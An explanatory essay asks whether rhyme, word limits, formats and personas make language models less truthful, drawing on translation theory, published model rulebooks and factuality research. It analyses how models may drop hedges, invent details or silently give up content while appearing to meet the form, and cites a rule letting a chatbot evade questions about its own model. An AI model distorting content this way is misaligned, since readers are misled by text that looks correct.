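# Do formal and stylistic demands make language models less truthful?

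## What counts as a formal demand, and what counts as distortion

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, summarise documents and rewrite text in almost any form a user asks for, such as a sonnet, a table, a fifty-word abstract or a letter in the voice of Sherlock Holmes. Each such request adds a second goal to accuracy, because the text must also scan, fit the space or sound like Holmes. The two goals can conflict for human writers. A poet who finds no rhyme for "Tuesday" may move the event to another day. Whether something similar happens to language models, how often and by what mechanism, is an empirical question. Comparing the relevant experiments requires fixed definitions of a few terms, starting with "demand" and "distortion".

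### How a model writes, and where a demand enters

A language model produces text in tokens, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models' behaviour, defines as units such as a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it and repeats the calculation. The text so far includes the user's instructions, so a request for rhyme makes rhyming words more likely at the ends of lines. Some models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer, which leaves room for planning. Within the answer, however, a token normally stays once it is written, and each one narrows what can follow. For example, if a line ends in "month", no common English word will rhyme with it.

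Most demands reach the model as plain instructions. A persona prompt, for example, is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person or character. Developers can also use stronger methods. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which can give it a lasting style. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token, while it writes. Developers can also try to reduce conflict between content and form through two-pass generation, in which the model first writes the content freely and then puts it into the required form.

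### Formal and stylistic demands

A formal demand is a requirement on the shape of a text that someone can check without judging its meaning. Rhyme, metre, length and output format are formal demands. A short script can count ten words, for example, or test whether a reply is valid JSON (a notation that programs use to exchange data). A stylistic demand concerns manner, such as tone, register, persona or the imitation of an author, and checking it requires a person or a model to judge the text.

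Many everyday requests mix formal and stylistic demands, so the two terms sort the parts of a request better than they sort whole requests. "Ten words" is formal and "be brief" is stylistic, though both have much the same aim. A headline has a length, but it also has a style, which uses the present tense and drops articles. A program could check a limerick's metre and rhyme scheme, but it couldn't check whether the limerick is funny, as convention expects, without judging meaning.

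The boundary between style and content is harder to draw. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) starts from the usual view that content is what a text conveys and style is how it conveys it. The paper surveys work on style transfer, the automatic rewriting of a text in another style with the same content, which assumes that the two can be separated. The results give some reason to doubt that assumption. Systems that preserved meaning mostly made only minimal changes of style, and bolder changes tended to make the text less readable. Those systems were far weaker than current models, so the results are better evidence about the distinction between style and content than about what is possible today.

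Some styles also carry more content than others, and *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) distinguishes two ways this happens. Rewriting expert prose for laypeople can keep the meaning but tends to lose details. Turning a negative review into a positive one, which researchers had long treated as a change of style, keeps most of the details but changes the meaning. It would be odd to blame a model for distorting the review when the user asked for a different message, so that request is better classed as a demand on content.

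### Distortion and its four kinds

Distortion is any difference between what a text conveys and what it should convey, judged against a source text or against the facts. It comes in four kinds. Omission leaves something out, addition puts something in, and substitution replaces one thing with another. A shift of certainty or scope makes a claim surer or broader than the evidence warrants. An invented news item can show all of them:

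> The council closed Mill Bridge on Tuesday. Inspectors had found cracks in two of its pillars, and repairs may take six months.

To compare versions of such a text one needs a unit smaller than the sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, use the atomic fact, a short statement that carries one piece of information. They had a practical reason: in 40% of the sentences they examined from ChatGPT, true and unsupported information stood side by side, so a verdict on the whole sentence would have been wrong either way. The news item holds five atomic facts:

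1. The council closed Mill Bridge.
2. The closure came on Tuesday.
3. Inspectors found cracks in the bridge's pillars.
4. The cracks are in two of the pillars.
5. Repairs may take six months.

The fifth contains a hedge, "may". The three versions that follow are illustrations, not outputs that anyone recorded from a model. The first is a rhymed couplet:

> The council closed Mill Bridge on Tuesday at ten;
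> Six months of repairs and it opens again.

The second is a headline of exactly ten words:

> Council shuts Mill Bridge for six months over cracked pillars

The third is a pirate's speech:

> Arr! The council closed Mill Bridge o' Tuesday. Inspectors found both her masts cracked, and she'll be six months in the mending!

| Version | Omission | Addition | Substitution | Shift of certainty or scope |
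|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplet | the inspectors, the cracks, the two pillars | the hour; the promise of reopening | none | "may" is gone |
| Headline | Tuesday, the inspectors, the number of pillars | the cracks as stated cause ("over") | length of closure for length of repairs | "may" is gone |
| Pirate | none | none | "masts" for pillars, if a reader takes the word literally | two of the pillars become all of them; "may" is gone |

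All three versions lose the hedge, but they are only illustrations and don't show how often models do this. They do show the difference between a distortion that the form requires and one that it only makes more likely. Ten words can hardly hold five facts, so the headline had to leave something out. It did not have to drop the "may": "Cracked Mill Bridge closed Tuesday; repairs may take six months" is also ten words long. The pirate version could have kept the hedge and the right number of pillars without weakening the accent. The couplet's "at ten" falls somewhere in between. It is there to rhyme with "again" at the end of the second line, but a more patient writer might have found a rhyme that was also true.

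The headline's "over" is easy to miss, but it explicitly connects the closure to the cracks. The news item only places the discovery of the cracks before the closure and lets the reader infer the connection. A list of atomic facts tends to lose such links.

Factual precision is the share of a text's atomic facts that a chosen source supports. The couplet makes five statements (the closure, the day, the hour, six months of repairs, the reopening) and the news item supports two, so its precision is 2/5, or 40%. A fall from 90% to 85% is a fall of 5 percentage points. The measure ignores omissions, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, so the bare line "The council closed Mill Bridge" scores 100%. *FactCorrector* (2026) therefore pairs precision with factual recall, the number of supported facts divided by a target number K, capped at 1. If K is five, the bare line's recall is 1/5. Both measures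 weigh every fact equally, so a wrong weekday counts as much as a wrong verdict in a murder trial.

### Agreement with the source and agreement with the world

Faithfulness is agreement with a given source text, and factuality is agreement with the facts of the world. Suppose the newspaper made a mistake, and the council really closed the bridge on Monday. A summary that keeps "Tuesday" is faithful but false. Correcting the day would make the summary true but no longer faithful. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a real example, in which a model reads a text that dates Google's founding to 2001 and answers 1998, the correct year, contradicting the text.

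The more familiar word, hallucination, is looser. It means false or unsupported content that a model presents as true, and researchers disagree about what falls under it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides hallucinations into conflicts with world knowledge and conflicts with the input or the model's own earlier text. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that the definition should exclude factuality and cover only output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input. By their definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. If a model is asked what a document says, and the document places the 2024 Games on Mars, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination even though Paris was the actual host.

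They argue that the remedies differ, because a model that declines to answer when unsure hallucinates less but knows no more than before. That is a good reason for developers to keep the two apart. The distinction matters less to someone who wants to know whether a rhyme misled a reader, since the reader ends up with the same false belief whatever the training data contained. The disagreement does matter in practice, because comparing scores across hallucination benchmarks partly means comparing definitions, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out.

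Faithfulness should mean only agreement with the source text here, so a missed rhyme is a failure of form, not a distortion. Some papers define it more broadly. *HAD* (2025) counts a missed format, length or tone as a faithfulness hallucination, though in a separate class from contradicting the input, and the 2026 survey's category also includes conflicts with instructions. Under these definitions, a model that drops the rhyme to keep the inspectors has made a faithfulness error. A total count of such errors would combine failures of form with distortions of the source, when the two need to be weighed against each other.

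### When a false line is an untruth

An actor who announces on stage that he has killed the king is not lying. Philosophers and AI developers often separate such lines from lies by distinguishing sincere from performative assertion. Someone who asserts a thing sincerely puts it forward as true and invites the listener to rely on it. In performative assertion, both sides understand that the speaker is playing a part, telling a story or arguing an assigned side. It is unclear what sincerity would mean inside a language model, so the distinction depends mainly on how the people involved understand the text.

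The companies that build the models have written rules on this. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists honesty under being "broadly ethical". The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rulebook lets a model write untrue things where a reasonable user would not expect the truth, as in creative writing, role-play or counterfactual reasoning. For example, the model may supply an unemployment rate of 2.3% when a user wants made-up official statistics for a satirical article. OpenAI has revised the text twice since then, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and the August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

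The October text also ranks its rules by how easily a request can override them. An implicit cue is enough to override a "guideline". In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override the rule against lying, so the pirate request doesn't permit the model to deceive the user. Similarly, if a user who is hearing about Mount Everest asks for a Nepalese accent, the model should continue with the facts in that accent. A reply about brave sherpas counts as a violation because it changes the content too.

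Hedges are less protected because the instruction to express uncertainty is only a guideline, so a style request could in principle override it implicitly. Under the rule against lying, however, the model should also clarify uncertainty where needed. OpenAI treats a lost hedge as an error in ordinary prose. For example, if a user asks why one company wants to buy another and neither has confirmed the plan, the model can begin with "There are reports suggesting" but can't state the motive as fact. Dropping the "may" from the Mill Bridge verse is the same kind of error.

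However, an instruction can permit a false statement without making it a performance. The same document lets a developer tell Fred, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, to say it doesn't know when users ask what model it runs on. The rules permit this evasion, but a user who asks sincerely still expects a straight answer. If the issue is whether the user is misled, that depends on what the user expects, and the instruction matters only so far as the user knows about it.

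Four harder cases put pressure on this test.

A persuasive essay is one-sided by design. OpenAI accepts a request to argue that cities should cap buildings at three storeys, and the person who asked knows that the other side is missing, so omitting counterarguments is not distortion for them. An invented figure for traffic deaths is distortion, because even readers who expect advocacy assume that statistics are real. If the essay appears in a newspaper, readers who never saw the request may also mistake its one-sidedness for someone's considered judgement.

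When a character in a story falsely assures his neighbours that a cracked bridge is safe, the reader knows he is lying, or soon finds out, and believes nothing false about any real bridge. But people do pick up facts from fiction, such as the dates in a historical novel or a thriller's account of how a poison works. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) allows additions in creative writing only if they introduce no false facts about the world. This is stricter than OpenAI's position on satire and would probably rule out a lot of ordinary fiction. It seems more workable to ask of each statement whether readers are likely to take it as true of the real world.

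The limerick that summarises a court case is the most awkward of the four. Suppose a court has ordered a baker to pay his neighbour damages. The limerick describes him sobbing into his dough, then says he went to jail, because "jail" rhymes with "stale". Readers expect a limerick to joke, but they also expect a summary to give the real outcome of the case. They will discount the sobbing but have no reason to doubt the jail sentence, so poetic licence covers only the sobbing.

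A model asked to give medical advice in a pirate's voice may change the wording but not the medical content. Suppose a leaflet allows four tablets a day and warns people with kidney disease to see a doctor first. The model may call the tablets doubloons and the patient a scurvy dog. Raising the dose to six would be distortion, because a sick person couldn't tell from the voice that the number was part of the act. Leaving out the kidney warning because it doesn't suit the character would also be distortion. OpenAI counts it as lying by omission when a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding.

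A formal demand suspends a statement's claim to truth only when readers understand it to do so, and this has to be judged separately for each statement in a text. Satire, once recognised, suspends the claim for nearly everything. Rhyme suspends it a little, perhaps enough for readers to forgive the "at ten" in a couplet. A word limit or a JSON format gives readers no hint of fiction, so a commuter who reads the ten-word headline about Mill Bridge will plan the next six months around it.

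## What translators have said about keeping form and meaning

Translators worked under formal and stylistic demands long before language models did. Someone translating a Russian stanza into English may have to keep its meaning while writing fourteen rhymed lines. Anyone who reads both languages can then compare the two texts and list the differences. For nearly three and a half centuries, translators have argued about which losses a form makes unavoidable and which come from haste or poor judgement. They mostly chose their examples to win arguments, so the examples can't show how often a form distorts meaning. But the examples do suggest what kinds of distortion to expect and where in a text to look for them.

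### How much freedom a form requires

In 1680 the English poet John Dryden sorted translations into three kinds, in a preface collected in *On Translation*. Metaphrase translates word by word and line by line. Paraphrase, which he recommended, follows the author's sense more strictly than the words, and may amplify that sense but not alter it. Imitation takes a few hints from the original and otherwise makes a new poem.

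Dryden objected that metaphrase gives the translator too much to manage: the author's thoughts, the author's words and their English counterparts, all of which must then fit metre and rhyme. He compared this to "dancing on ropes with fettered legs", where a careful dancer may avoid a fall but won't look graceful. His best example is Horace, who put the first three lines of Homer's *Odyssey* into two lines of Latin that are clear and graceful but leave out the sufferings of Ulysses, a considerable part of the sentence. He objected to imitation because a reader who wants to know what an author thought expects "the payment of a debt" and won't always be content with a present instead.

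Dryden kept rhyme all the same in his 1697 *Aeneid*, written in couplets, and admitted that he had left some things out and added others. He hoped that he had omitted only circumstantial details and that his additions were "easily deduced from Virgil's sense". Space was part of the problem, because English often needs two words for one in Latin, and Virgil sometimes uses two figures of speech in a line where the English has room for one. Dryden's test for additions is still useful, because a detail that readers could have worked out from the original does little harm. The hour in the Mill Bridge couplet fails that test, since nothing in the news item implies that the council closed the bridge at ten.

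### Natural style and borrowed voices

The damage that a change of manner can do is less obvious. In 1813 the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher argued in *On the Different Methods of Translating* that a translator has only two options. He can move the reader toward the writer, so that German readers of Tacitus keep sensing a Roman at work, or move the writer toward the reader, so that Tacitus speaks as a German would. Schleiermacher thought that mixing the two gave unreliable results, and he had little hope for the second. He reasoned that people's thoughts take shape in the language they grow up with, so nobody can say what Tacitus would have thought and written as a German. A translator who tries anyway soon meets things he can't express in the new voice. In a comedy he must cut or replace them, and in philosophy he may end up replacing the author's whole system of concepts.

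Schleiermacher limited this strong claim to scholarship and art. He excluded business interpreting, because he thought the difficulties arose where external facts and visible objects don't fully settle what the words mean. By that standard, putting a text into a pirate's accent should not change a dose of four tablets, but it might change a moral judgement or a piece of political analysis.

The American linguist Eugene Nida (1964), in *Principles of Correspondence*, drew a similar distinction from Bible translation. Formal equivalence matches the original as closely as possible in form and content, with poetry for poetry and sentence for sentence. ("Formal" here refers to the form of the original, whereas a formal demand can impose any form.) Dynamic equivalence aims to give new readers the same relationship to the text that its first readers had. For example, Paul asks the Romans to greet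 one another with a holy kiss. A translator who seeks formal equivalence keeps the kiss and explains the custom in a footnote. J. B. Phillips, whose version Nida considered strongly dynamic, wrote "a hearty handshake all around" instead. This substitution may help a churchgoer who wants to know how to behave, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know how early Christians greeted each other.

Since a translation can't match both the form and the effect, Nida concluded that "Something must give!" In his account, translators usually sacrifice the form. They turn Greek hexameters into iambic pentameters and rhymed verse into free verse, and Bible translators generally turn Hebrew poetry into dignified prose. Sometimes a translation can keep both, as in Genesis, where the Hebrew word for "woman", *isshah*, derives from *ish*, "man", and English has a similar pair. Such matches are rare, so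 Nida gave meaning priority over style.

A user who insists on a sonnet rules out that solution. If the rhyme has to stay and the model can't find an accurate phrase that rhymes, it has to change the content.

Even without a fixed form, the wish for smooth prose can change a text. In 1985 the French translator and theorist Antoine Berman listed twelve "deforming tendencies" that he thought affected every translation, mostly without the translator's knowledge. Translators tidy the syntax, clarify, expand, make the style more elegant (or more folksy), replace vivid words with flat ones and use one word where the author used several. The other six destroy rhythms, hidden networks of related words, patterns of sentence construction, local speech, idioms and the interplay of several languages within a text. Clarification is the most relevant to truthfulness, because it makes definite what the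 author left indefinite, which can remove a hedge.

### Fluency and faithfulness in 106 novels

If Berman was right, the smoothest translations should tend to be the least accurate. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) looked for that pattern in 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. The translations came from people, Google Translate, and TranslateGemma, a small open language model built for translation.

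To measure fluency, the researchers replaced every word with its part of speech and trained a classifier to tell translated paragraphs from paragraphs in 115 novels originally written in English. The classifier was right 76% of the time. The more a translation resembled original English, the higher its fluency score. To measure faithfulness, they used COMET-KIWI, a program that uses a source text and its translation to predict how highly people would rate the translation.

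The correlation between fluency and faithfulness was negative but very small. On a scale from −1 to 1, it was about −0.04 overall, −0.09 for paragraphs under 100 words and −0.02 for longer ones. Longer paragraphs scored lower on both measures, which hid part of the negative relationship. With length held constant, the overall figure was −0.08, which still means that a paragraph's rank for fluency accounts for less than 1% of the variation in its rank for faithfulness. The figure was −0.08 for human translators, −0.05 for Google Translate and +0.01 for TranslateGemma.

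The automatic metrics make even this small effect hard to interpret. Griebel and Underwood acknowledge that COMET-KIWI may favour translations that stay close to the source's structure and wording. This bias would lower the scores of natural English even when no meaning was lost, which alone could produce a negative correlation. They checked the metric by having TranslateGemma's English translated back into the source language and comparing the result with the original. Paragraphs with higher COMET-KIWI scores did come back closer to the original. But a stiff, literal translation is also easy to translate back, so the check doesn't rule out the bias.

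The fluency measure reflects only sentence structure, and it takes its standard of good English from novels published between 1800 and 1930, so it may penalise modern phrasing. Neither score identifies particular errors, such as a lost hedge or an invented cause. The results are compatible with either a slight trade-off between fluency and accuracy or none. They have little bearing on rhyme or strict length requirements, because the translators of these novels were writing ordinary prose.

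### Rhyme and *Eugene Onegin*

The best-known quarrel about rhyme concerns Alexander Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, a Russian novel in verse written mostly in rhymed fourteen-line stanzas. In *Problems of Translation*, the novelist Vladimir Nabokov (1955) called the clumsiest literal translation "a thousand times more useful than the prettiest paraphrase". He was then working on his own translation of the novel, which was published in 1964, unrhymed and with a vast commentary.

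Nabokov's *Foreword* (1963) to that translation also divides translations into three kinds. A paraphrastic translation is a free version with omissions and additions. A lexical one gives the basic meanings of the words in their original order. A literal one, the only kind he considered true translation, gives the exact meaning in context as nearly as the other language allows. He illustrated all three with the poem's opening lines. In his literal version, Onegin's uncle falls seriously ill and "has made one respect him". In the rhymed paraphrase, the uncle wins "universal recognition", which rhymes with "in the best tradition" but changes respect to recognition and widens its scope with the word "universal".

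Nabokov went on to say that keeping the rhymes while translating the whole poem literally is "mathematically impossible". He gave no calculation to support this, but he had tried a rhymed version himself. *From Pushkin's "Eugene Onegin"* (Nabokov, 1945) includes a rhymed translation of a passage about waves at a woman's feet, and the 1955 essay translates the same lines without rhyme.

| Literal version, 1955 | Rhymed version, 1945 | Changes |
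|---|---|---|
| "I recollect the sea before a storm" | "I see the surf, the storm-rack flying" | Substitution: a memory becomes a present sight. Addition: the driven clouds, whose "flying" rhymes with "dying". |
| "O how I envied" | "Oh, how I wanted to compete" | Substitution: rivalry for envy. "Compete" rhymes with "feet". |
| "the waves that ran in turbulent succession" | "with the tremulous breakers dying" | Omission: the waves no longer run one after another. Substitution: trembling for turbulence, and dying for lying down. |
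| "to lie down at her feet with love" | "in adoration at her feet" | Substitution: adoration for love, which is stronger. |

The woman's feet are in the Russian, but "compete" is there to rhyme with "feet." "Dying" loosely renders the waves lying down, while "flying" has no counterpart in the original. In each pair, one word carries some of Pushkin's meaning and the other mainly supplies the rhyme. This suggests checking the ends of lines for distortion, though "tremulous" shows that it can occur elsewhere. Nabokov made both translations and knew what the Russian meant in 1945, so ignorance can't explain the changes, although his views on translation had hardened by 1955.

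Ignorance is harder to rule out when the translators differ. In the literal version of another stanza, Onegin's pleasures in the country sometimes include "a white-skinned dark-eyed girl's young and fresh kiss". *Problems of Translation* compares several rhymed versions of the line. Henry Spalding added that the kiss was "uncontaminated" and left out the white skin. Dorothea Radin moved the youth from the kiss to the girl's "bright and youthful looks". Babette Deutsch wrote "if a black-eyed girl permitted", which makes a plain report conditional, and so less certain, and gives the girl a choice. Nabokov took the line as an allusion to Onegin's relations with his serf girls and found Deutsch's version "incredibly coy".

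All three translators had to rhyme, but each changed something different, so the need to rhyme can't have dictated any one of these changes. The 1963 foreword attributes omissions and additions to the needs of the form, what the translator thinks readers want, and the translator's ignorance. Similarly, if a language model makes a false statement in a limerick, the form is to blame only if the model would have got the fact right in plain prose.

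In *Translating poetry* (1975), the Belgian theorist André Lefevere compared English translations of Catullus's 64th poem from 1870 to 1970 and found seven strategies. According to the summary in NPTEL's *Central Issues in Translation*, part of an Indian university course, phonemic translation often loses the meaning, and literal translation may distort both meaning and style. The other five strategies also have drawbacks.

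| Strategy | What the translator tries to keep | What the translator sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Phonemic | the sounds of the original | often the meaning |
| Literal | the sense of each word | style, and sometimes the sense of the whole |
| Metrical | the metre | wording and syntax that don't fit it |
| Poetry into prose | most of the sense | the verse, and the emphasis it gives to particular words |
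| Rhymed | a regular metre with rhyme | exact sense and natural word order |
| Blank verse | a regular line, with closer wording than rhyme allows | natural phrasing, wherever a line needs filling or trimming |
| Interpretation | the substance, or only the subject | the form, and in the freest versions most of the content |

Lefevere was particularly hard on the rhymed versions, whose translators had to satisfy metre and rhyme at once. Catullus did not write in rhyme, so these translators had added that constraint themselves. In this they resemble a model asked to write a news report in couplets more than Pushkin's translators do.

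### Early choices limit later ones

The Czech theorist Jiří Levý, in his 1967 essay *Translation as a Decision Process* (reprinted 2012), described translating as a series of moves, as in a game, each of which forces a choice among alternatives. He called the set of possible solutions at each move a paradigm, according to the abstract of another reprint (Levý, 2000). One of his examples was the title of Bertolt Brecht's play *Der gute Mensch von Sezuan*. German *Mensch* covers both sexes, so a translator who wants an idiomatic English title must choose between "good man" and "good woman", and later choices have to fit that one. Levý also thought that translators rarely look through the whole paradigm and usually take the solution that promises the most effect for the least effort.

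A formal demand shrinks the paradigm, the set of wordings to choose from. There may be a dozen ways to say that the council closed a bridge, but perhaps only one of them rhymes. A formal demand also makes early choices restrict later ones more. Once the first line of the Mill Bridge couplet ends with "ten", for example, an easy way to finish the second is to promise that the bridge "opens again".

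Translators can go back and change the first line, but a model normally can't do this within its answer. The order of choices should therefore matter more for a model, unless it drafts in hidden reasoning first. For example, if a JSON format puts the verdict before the reasons, the model's reasons are likely to support whatever verdict it chose.

### The case for constraints

The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took the opposite view in *Le Ton beau de Marot* (1997). The book's main example is a French poem by Clément Marot, with 28 rhymed lines of three syllables each, which Hofstadter and many others translated repeatedly. He argued that a constraint rules out the first phrase that comes to mind, often a cliché, and makes the writer keep looking, which can lead to a better one. He applied the argument to *Onegin* too. According to *Following a train of thought* (2013), a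 blog post on the poem and Tchaikovsky's opera, he gave the poem two chapters of the book and published his own translation in 1999.

Defenders of rhyme can also argue that form is part of what a poem conveys, so leaving it out distorts the poem. The Slavist Edward J. Brown, in *Round Two Nabokov versus Pushkin*, complained that Nabokov's literal version gives no impression of the original's "brilliant verbal choreography", and he much preferred Walter Arndt's verse translation. Even Nida, who put meaning first, thought that a prose translation of a lyric poem was not an adequate equivalent. Keeping both form and meaning is especially hard with a concise poet. Arndt, in *Pushkin Threefold*, quotes the critic Edmund Wilson, who thought Pushkin was difficult because of how much he "says" in "so few words".

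Much of this disagreement depends on how many wordings count as having the same meaning. Suppose each acceptable wording of a line has a 5% chance of ending in the right sound, independently of the others. With n wordings, the chance that at least one rhymes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one wording, 40% for ten and 95% for sixty. Nabokov accepted hardly more than one wording for each line, so "impossible" is a fair description of rhyming thousands of lines by his standard. A news item allows far more wordings, because "the council closed the bridge" and "the bridge is shut, on the council's orders" state the same fact.

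On this view, a writer who keeps searching should often find a rhyme that is also true, and most distortion comes from stopping too soon. The numbers are only an illustration, but they make Hofstadter's position testable. If he is right, a model that can draft and revise should distort less than one that has to answer at once. But his argument has a gap, because the improvements he had in mind were mostly in wit and liveliness, and a writer searching for a wittier phrase will preserve the facts only by insisting on keeping them.

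Translators also defend form by pointing to compensation, which means making up for a loss in one place with a gain in another. If a pun doesn't work in English, the translator can add one a few lines later. Schleiermacher consoled translators with a version of this idea. He said that a translator who has only a worn-out word for an author's fresh one can do better at another point, and so achieve in the work as a whole what he can't achieve in every instance. Dryden let the poet Abraham Cowley add to Pindar and cut him, because Cowley could make amends with something better of his own, but he thought translators in general had no such right. He compared them to a portrait painter, who may not alter the sitter's nose to improve the picture.

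Compensation works well for effects such as humour, which readers experience over a whole page, but less well for facts. If a rhymed summary leaves the inspectors out of the first couplet, it can mention them in the second, though a strict word limit may leave no room for this. But if it gives the wrong day for the bridge closure, accurate details elsewhere won't help a reader who relies on that day.

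The New Zealand translator Peter Low applied a similar idea to songs. His pentathlon principle has five criteria: singability, sense, naturalness, rhythm and rhyme. Like a pentathlete, the translator aims for the best total and accepts a weaker result on one criterion to do better on another. In *Translating Songs that Rhyme*, Low (2008) warned that rhyme should not dominate the text, as it did when the Scottish Psalter turned Hebrew poetry into "rhyming doggerel". An imperfect rhyme can be worth accepting if it preserves the sense.

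This is sensible advice for songs, but a total score is the wrong standard for a medical leaflet, because a good rhyme can't make up for a wrong dose. In a leaflet, the sense has to reach a fixed minimum before the other criteria count. The principle also assumes that the form is flexible, which may be true when a user would accept a near-rhyme but isn't when a script checks for exactly ten words.

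### What to expect from language models

A translator always has a source text. So does a model that summarises an article or rewrites it in verse, so the comparison holds fairly well there. A model that answers a question often has only what it learned in training, and it has to work out what is true while it works out how to say it. This is easier in one way, because the model can choose which facts to include. If a user asks for a limerick about bridges, the model can use any facts that fit the rhyme, whereas Pushkin's translator has to keep the uncle. But readers have no original to compare with the answer, and omission is harder to define because it depends on what the question called for.

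Translators' examples may also exaggerate how much meaning writers lose by keeping to a form, since some of the loss comes from moving between languages. Dryden was short of space partly because English needs more words than Latin. A model that turns an English report into English verse doesn't have that problem.

Within those limits, the theory makes a prediction for each kind of demand. The last column of the table gives a result that would count against that prediction.

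| Demand | Predicted distortion | Reason | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme | Substitution and padding (additions that fill out the line), especially near line ends | Few accurate wordings end in the right sound | False statements are no more common in rhyme than in plain prose on the same facts |
| Strict length | Omission and lost hedges | Qualifications take up space, and the sentence still reads well without them | Shorter versions leave out whole facts but keep the hedges on the rest |
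| Fixed format | Early commitment: the model settles on an answer before working it out, and later text follows it | The format forces a choice, and what comes next has to fit | Accuracy is the same whether the answer comes before or after the reasoning |
| Borrowed voice | The beliefs that go with the voice, as substitutions or additions | Manner and thought are hard to separate, at least outside plain matters of fact | The wording changes with the voice but the factual claims stay the same |

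## The argument that form costs truth, premise by premise

The predictions for rhyme, length, format and voice all rest on one general argument, which has three premises:

1. A demand rules out some wordings.
2. Sometimes no true wording that the model can find is left.
3. The model then keeps the form, gives up content and does not say so.

When all three premises hold, the reader gets a distorted text that looks like a success. But each premise can fail without the others. A demand may leave many true wordings available, the model may find one by searching, or it may break the form or admit that it couldn't meet the request. Evidence that models struggle with a form therefore doesn't show that the form makes them less truthful.

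### What a demand rules out

The first premise is true of formal demands because they exclude some wordings by definition. A ten-word limit, for example, rules out every eleven-word sentence. Stylistic demands only make some wordings unlikely. A model writing as a pirate is unlikely to say that inspectors "cannot at present exclude" a longer closure, but it could express the same doubt in character with "mayhap".

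The obvious objection is that a demand can rule out some wordings of a fact without ruling out the fact itself. A model can still report that Mill Bridge is closed when thousands of sentences saying so are ruled out, as long as one acceptable sentence remains. Whether a demand harms truth depends on which wordings it removes, and a short calculation gives the exact condition.

### When a constraint makes truth less likely

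Suppose that a model answering in plain prose gives a true answer with probability P(true), and let C stand for meeting the demand. Suppose also that the software samples exactly: it draws answers as usual, discards those that miss the form and keeps the first one that meets it. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that this answer is true:

P(true | C) = P(C | true) × P(true) / P(C)

A demand lowers the share of true answers only if false answers meet it more often than true ones do. P(C) is the share of all answers that meet the demand, and P(C | true) and P(C | false) are the shares of true and false answers that do. The demand lowers the share of true answers only if P(C | true) is smaller than P(C). Since P(C) is a weighted average of P(C | true) and P(C | false), this happens only when P(C | true) is smaller than P(C | false).

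Take a model that is right 90% of the time in prose. Suppose 2% of its true answers happen to rhyme, and 10% of its false ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are true and 18 of those rhyme, while 100 are false and 10 of those rhyme. That leaves 28 rhyming answers, of which 18 are true, or about 64%. Other rates give very different results:

| True answers that meet the demand | False answers that meet it | Share of the remaining answers that are true |
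|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 64% |
| 2% | 2% | 90% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 90% |
| 10% | 2% | 98% |

The third row shows that difficulty alone does not lower accuracy. Only one answer in 5,000 meets that demand, but accuracy stays at 90% because true and false answers are equally likely to meet it. In the last row, the demand raises accuracy. A tight word limit could have this effect, because a shorter answer contains fewer claims that might be wrong. It may also omit more, which the calculation does not account for.

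The formula compares the rates at which true and false answers fit the form, and the larger number of false answers doesn't automatically make their rate higher. A bridge has only one true closing time, so a writer who doesn't mind being wrong can pick any hour that rhymes, but a given false hour isn't necessarily more likely to rhyme than the true one.

The number of wordings matters for a different reason. Each user needs an answer to one particular question. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on each of ten questions with one-word answers, and its answers must now fit a given rhyme. The true answer fits the rhyme for only one question, but a tenth of the false answers to each question fit it. Across all ten questions, true and false answers are equally likely to rhyme, at 10%. But on nine of the questions, every rhyming answer is false. On the other question, the rhyming answer is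 nearly always true, so average accuracy falls from 90% to about 10%.

If each true answer had sixty equally likely wordings instead of one, then for almost every question about a tenth of them would rhyme, and accuracy would stay close to 90%. Even a strict form therefore reduces accuracy little when true answers can be worded in many ways.

Real systems seldom sample exactly. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* that constrained decoding often distorts the model's probabilities. A plain instruction also changes them, since a model asked for a limerick doesn't write prose and discard whatever fails to rhyme. It may do better than the formula predicts if it looks for rhymes that are also true, or worse if the request leads it to invent details, as poets often do. The formula is therefore best used as a baseline.

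### Finding a true wording that fits

The second premise concerns the wordings a model can find, which may be far fewer than those that exist. The main objection is that models have several ways to find more.

One way a model can meet a formal demand without saying something false is to paraphrase. For example, it can replace "six months" with "half a year", which rhymes with "pier" and "clear". If the model can reason before answering, it can also revise by trying several endings, dropping those that lead to a false statement, and changing the first line if none are left.

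Searching through even a few drafts can help a lot. If the model in the 64% example writes three drafts that meet the form, and its errors are independent, at least one draft will be true about 95% of the time. If the model can also recognise false drafts, it can choose a true one. However, errors are rarely independent. A model that wrongly believes the bridge closed on Monday may put Monday in every draft, and rewriting will not reveal the mistake.

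A model can also meet a formal demand and stay truthful by saying less. If the closing day doesn't fit the rhyme, the verse can leave it out and still be true, but the omission matters if the user asked for the day.

The premise is most plausible where the content is fixed and there are few ways to word it, as with names, dates, doses and legal terms. If the maximum dose of a drug is four tablets a day, its leaflet has to include the number four in some form.

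### How models plan a rhyme

A model can find a true line more easily if it chooses the ending first. To find out whether models do this, researchers have examined the models' internal activations during couplet writing.

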